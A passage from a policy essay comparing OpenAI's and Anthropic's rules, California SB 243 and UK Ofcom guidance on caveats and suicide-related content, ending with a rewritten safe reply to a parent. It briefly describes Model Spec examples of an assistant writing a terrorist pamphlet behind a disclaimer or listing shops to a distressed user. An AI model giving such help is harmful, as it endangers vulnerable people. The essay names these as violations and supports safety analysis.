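OpenAI has since extended this approach. Its Model Spec sets out public rules for how its models should behave. The April 2025 version required "refusal or extra caution" for some harmful requests (OpenAI, 2025), and OpenAI later changed this wording to "refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date the change in refusal style to September 2025.

In October 2025, the company widened its guidance on self-harm to cover delusions and mania, and in December it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. An update in August 2026 dealt mainly with relationships between teenagers and chatbots, false premises in users' questions, and guidance that newer models no longer needed. The company did not announce a replacement for safe completions or the meaningful-facilitation threshold in any of these updates.

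The company has meanwhile tried to cut caveats from ordinary conversation. In March 2026, it updated its GPT-5.3 Instant model, partly to reduce "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". This is compatible with stricter limits on content, because adding a warning to a harmless answer does nothing for safety.

Rules for teenagers try to separate users by risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), ChatGPT should take extra care with teenagers on self-harm, dangerous activities and disordered eating. The company was also introducing a system that would estimate users' ages and treat them as under 18 when it was unsure. This may protect some vulnerable people, but age is a crude measure of vulnerability, and suicidal adults would still depend on the general rules.

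### OpenAI's rules and Anthropic's judgement

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, from adjustable defaults. The limits on dangerous information and self-harm are hard rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) prohibits the assistant from giving detailed, actionable steps for harmful acts. When information has both harmful and legitimate uses, the assistant should give neutral facts without instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the danger. A historical or educational purpose doesn't create an exception.

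OpenAI says that adding a caveat does not make disallowed content acceptable. In one example, a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to a terrorist group. The assistant condemns the group, says it does not endorse the ideology, and writes the pamphlet anyway. OpenAI marks this as a violation, with the comment "Content is disallowed, even with a disclaimer". In another example, a user who wants to build a weapon asks for the volume of a sphere. The assistant declines to help with the weapon but then supplies the volume "if you're just asking" about geometry. OpenAI marks this as a violation too.

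OpenAI requires the assistant to withhold the means of self-harm and offer support. A person who asks for suicide methods should get sympathy, encouragement to talk to someone and a crisis line. In a harder example, a user who has just lost a job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could be used in a suicide. A reply that expresses sympathy and then lists shops violates the rule. The same question would be harmless without the worrying context, so the assistant must notice the context to follow the rule.

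A referral can also be inadequate. When a user says they might kill themselves, OpenAI counts "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one", followed by a helpline number, as a violation. It prefers a reply that responds to the person's feelings before giving the number. OpenAI does want a short disclaimer on medical, legal and financial information, evidently to protect against error rather than to permit dangerous information.

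One exception is that the assistant may translate or summarise a dangerous text the user supplies, because someone who already has the text gains little from this (the argument from a high *a*). But the assistant may not fill in gaps or correct mistakes, which is a sensible limit given that some of Biddle's patients checked method information against several sources before trusting it.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of its more detailed policies may contain the hazardous information they are meant to suppress, and gives this as one reason to keep certain policies confidential. A rule against revealing a fact is easiest to apply if it states the fact. Keeping the rule secret avoids publishing that fact, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the company restricts.

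Anthropic relies more on judgement. It says in its constitution that it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, although it has a few absolute prohibitions, such as giving significant help with a biological weapons attack. For most dual-use questions, it asks Claude to weigh the benefits and harms across everyone who might plausibly send the message. It also has more specific guidelines on subjects such as medical advice, so the constitution alone does not determine whether Claude should state a particular quantity.

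Anthropic uses a caveat as an example of how rules can go wrong. If it trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the user, Claude might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping people. Anthropic also says that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. It still sets a fixed rule for emergencies. A passage of the constitution that appears in TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* requires Claude always to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

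The two companies disagree less than their styles suggest. Anthropic accepts that rules make sense when mistakes would do great harm, when judgement may be unreliable, or when people would otherwise have an incentive to manipulate the model. Operational detail about suicide meets all three conditions, because a death is irreversible, an assistant often can't tell who is asking, and a determined person has a strong reason to lie. Anthropic's argument against rigid rules is much stronger for referrals, because a useful referral depends on what the person has already tried and what they need. A developer could therefore have a firm rule about what to leave out and use judgement about what to offer instead.

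Both documents describe intentions, and both companies admit that their models do not always live up to them.

### California's law on companion chatbots

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. The law covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that respond in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. A general assistant that people also use for companionship may well fall under the law, though its operator could dispute that.

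Operators may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service, and operators must publish details of it.

The words "including, but not limited to" come before the requirement to refer people to a crisis service, so a company that merely added a helpline to harmful answers would have only part of the required protocol. But the law requires a protocol, not that every answer be safe, so a single harmful answer would not necessarily prove a violation. The legislature also didn't define "suicide content". Read literally, the phrase could cover prevention advice, which the legislature can hardly have intended, since the law itself requires crisis referrals.

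Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. They must show that the violation caused the injury, which may be as hard as in existing lawsuits over chatbots.

From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. They must describe their protocols, but they don't have to count harmful answers. If one chatbot gave a helpline to 1,000 people in distress, and another gave 1,000 similar people the same helpline along with details of a method, both operators would report 1,000 referrals. The figures could help show how often chatbots detect a risk, but they would be a poor way to compare safety.

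### Instructions for suicide under British law

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 has two sets of rules that bear on cautioned answers. One covers illegal content and protects everyone. The other restricts legal but harmful content, and Fenwick (2026) notes that it applies only to under-18s. The strictest category in the rules for children includes content that encourages, promotes or provides instructions for suicide. Social media and other services where users share content must try to prevent children from seeing this material, and search services must minimise the risk that children will see it.

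Ofcom, the British communications regulator, says in *Protecting Children from Harms Online* (2025) that content "provides instructions" if it describes a method in enough detail for someone to copy, even if the person who posted it meant no harm. A sincere account of recovery can qualify if it explains how the person attempted suicide, and so can a post describing an unusual or new method. Ofcom does not want services to block genuine safety information, such as warning signs, healthy ways of coping or where to find help. It also generally permits a brief mention of suicide where the method is well known and the post gives little detail.

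Services likely to be used by children had until 24 July 2025 to assess these risks, according to Ofcom's *Protecting people from online suicide and self harm material*. The guidance is for user-to-user and search services, so whether it applies to an AI assistant depends on how the assistant works. An assistant that searches the web, or a platform where users share chatbot replies, seems more likely to be covered than a private chatbot without web search.

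The rules on illegal content set a higher bar, because encouraging or assisting suicide is a crime only when it is intentional. In September 2025, the government announced that it would also make encouraging serious self-harm a priority offence, one that services must give particular attention to (Digital Policy Alert, *Government announced amendment to Online Safety Act 2023*).

A caveat thus has a different effect under each rule.

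| Rule | What it restricts | Effect of a caveat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Detailed, actionable help with harmful acts | Does not make the detail acceptable |
| SB 243 | Companion chatbots without a protocol against self-harm content | A crisis referral is one required part of the protocol |
| British rules for children | Instructions for suicide that someone could copy | The instructions still count |
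| British criminal offence | Intentional encouragement or assistance | May be evidence that the person did not intend to encourage suicide |

A caveat matters most to the criminal offence, which depends on intention. Someone who writes "please don't do this" and gives a helpline has some evidence of good intentions, though a prosecutor could argue that the warning was a pretence. It is unclear how a court would apply a test of intention to a reply that no human wrote. Under the rules for children, intentions are irrelevant, so a warning above instructions changes nothing. A warning may help a borderline post that has no instructions, because it can make the post less likely to seem to promote suicide.

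British law leaves a gap in its protection of adults. If someone posts copyable instructions with a sincere warning and no intention of encouraging suicide, the post could be off limits to children but still legal for adults to see. SB 243, by contrast, requires a protocol that protects users of any age.

Ofcom's guidance also shows that a regulator can define dangerous content without repeating it. It opens with a content warning and a list of helplines, then describes prohibited posts in terms such as "an unusual, emerging or novel method". Moderators can apply that description without readers learning a new method from it.

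### Rewriting the answer about M

In the first section, a parent asked an assistant about method M after a teenager mentioned it. Under these rules, a better answer than the original might read as follows, where D is a symptom that needs medical attention.

> "If your child may be in immediate danger, stay with them and call emergency services. If you think they have already tried this, get medical help now, even if they seem well. D is a warning sign, but don't wait for it. If they are safe now, ask them calmly whether they are thinking about suicide. Asking doesn't seem to put the idea in people's heads. Lock away medicines and anything else they might use to hurt themselves. A crisis line can help you work out what to do next."

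The revised answer omits the quantity, the step, and the claim that M works more often than N. The parent has already named M, so the assistant doesn't need to repeat it. If a parent asks only how to keep a troubled teenager safe, the assistant should not introduce M.

The answer puts help first, in line with the World Health Organization's preference for news stories. A frightened parent may stop reading after two sentences, so those sentences should say what to do. A determined teenager posing as a parent might skip them, but would find no harmful instructions further down.

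The danger sign needs the most care. It should tell the parent when to get help without explaining how M causes harm. A symptom is usually better than a physical trace, because a list of traces would also tell a teenager what to hide. The advice to get help before D appears keeps a parent from taking the absence of D as proof that the child is safe.

This answer could score well on both safety and helpfulness under OpenAI's formula. It would also fit Ofcom's description of safety information more easily than the original, which contained details someone could copy.

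One objection is that this answer fails people with legitimate reasons to ask. A nurse may need the quantity to judge a patient's risk, a novelist may want a plausible scene, and a student may have an exam on poisons. Most people who ask are probably harmless, but the assistant treats them all as if they might harm themselves. Some may turn to a forum where the information is worse and nobody mentions a crisis line. Anthropic's point that unhelpfulness is never automatically safe applies here.

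This objection has some force, but it is weakest for the parent, who needs a poison centre rather than the quantity. The novelist can write the scene without a working method. The nurse and the student are mostly just inconvenienced, since they usually have clinical references and teachers. A suicidal person who receives the quantity may die. Even if such people are a small minority of those who ask, the rewritten answer seems better as a general policy.

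The reply is less convincing when the detail protects people, as in harm reduction. For example, a patient needs to know the safe dose of a prescribed medicine. An assistant should give that dose without adding the lethal dose, and should not treat every question about quantities as a question about suicide.

A developer could offer a separate service for professionals who need more information. Anthropic already has some specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution. A hospital that provides such a model knows which staff are using it, whereas anyone can type "I am a nurse" into a public chatbot.
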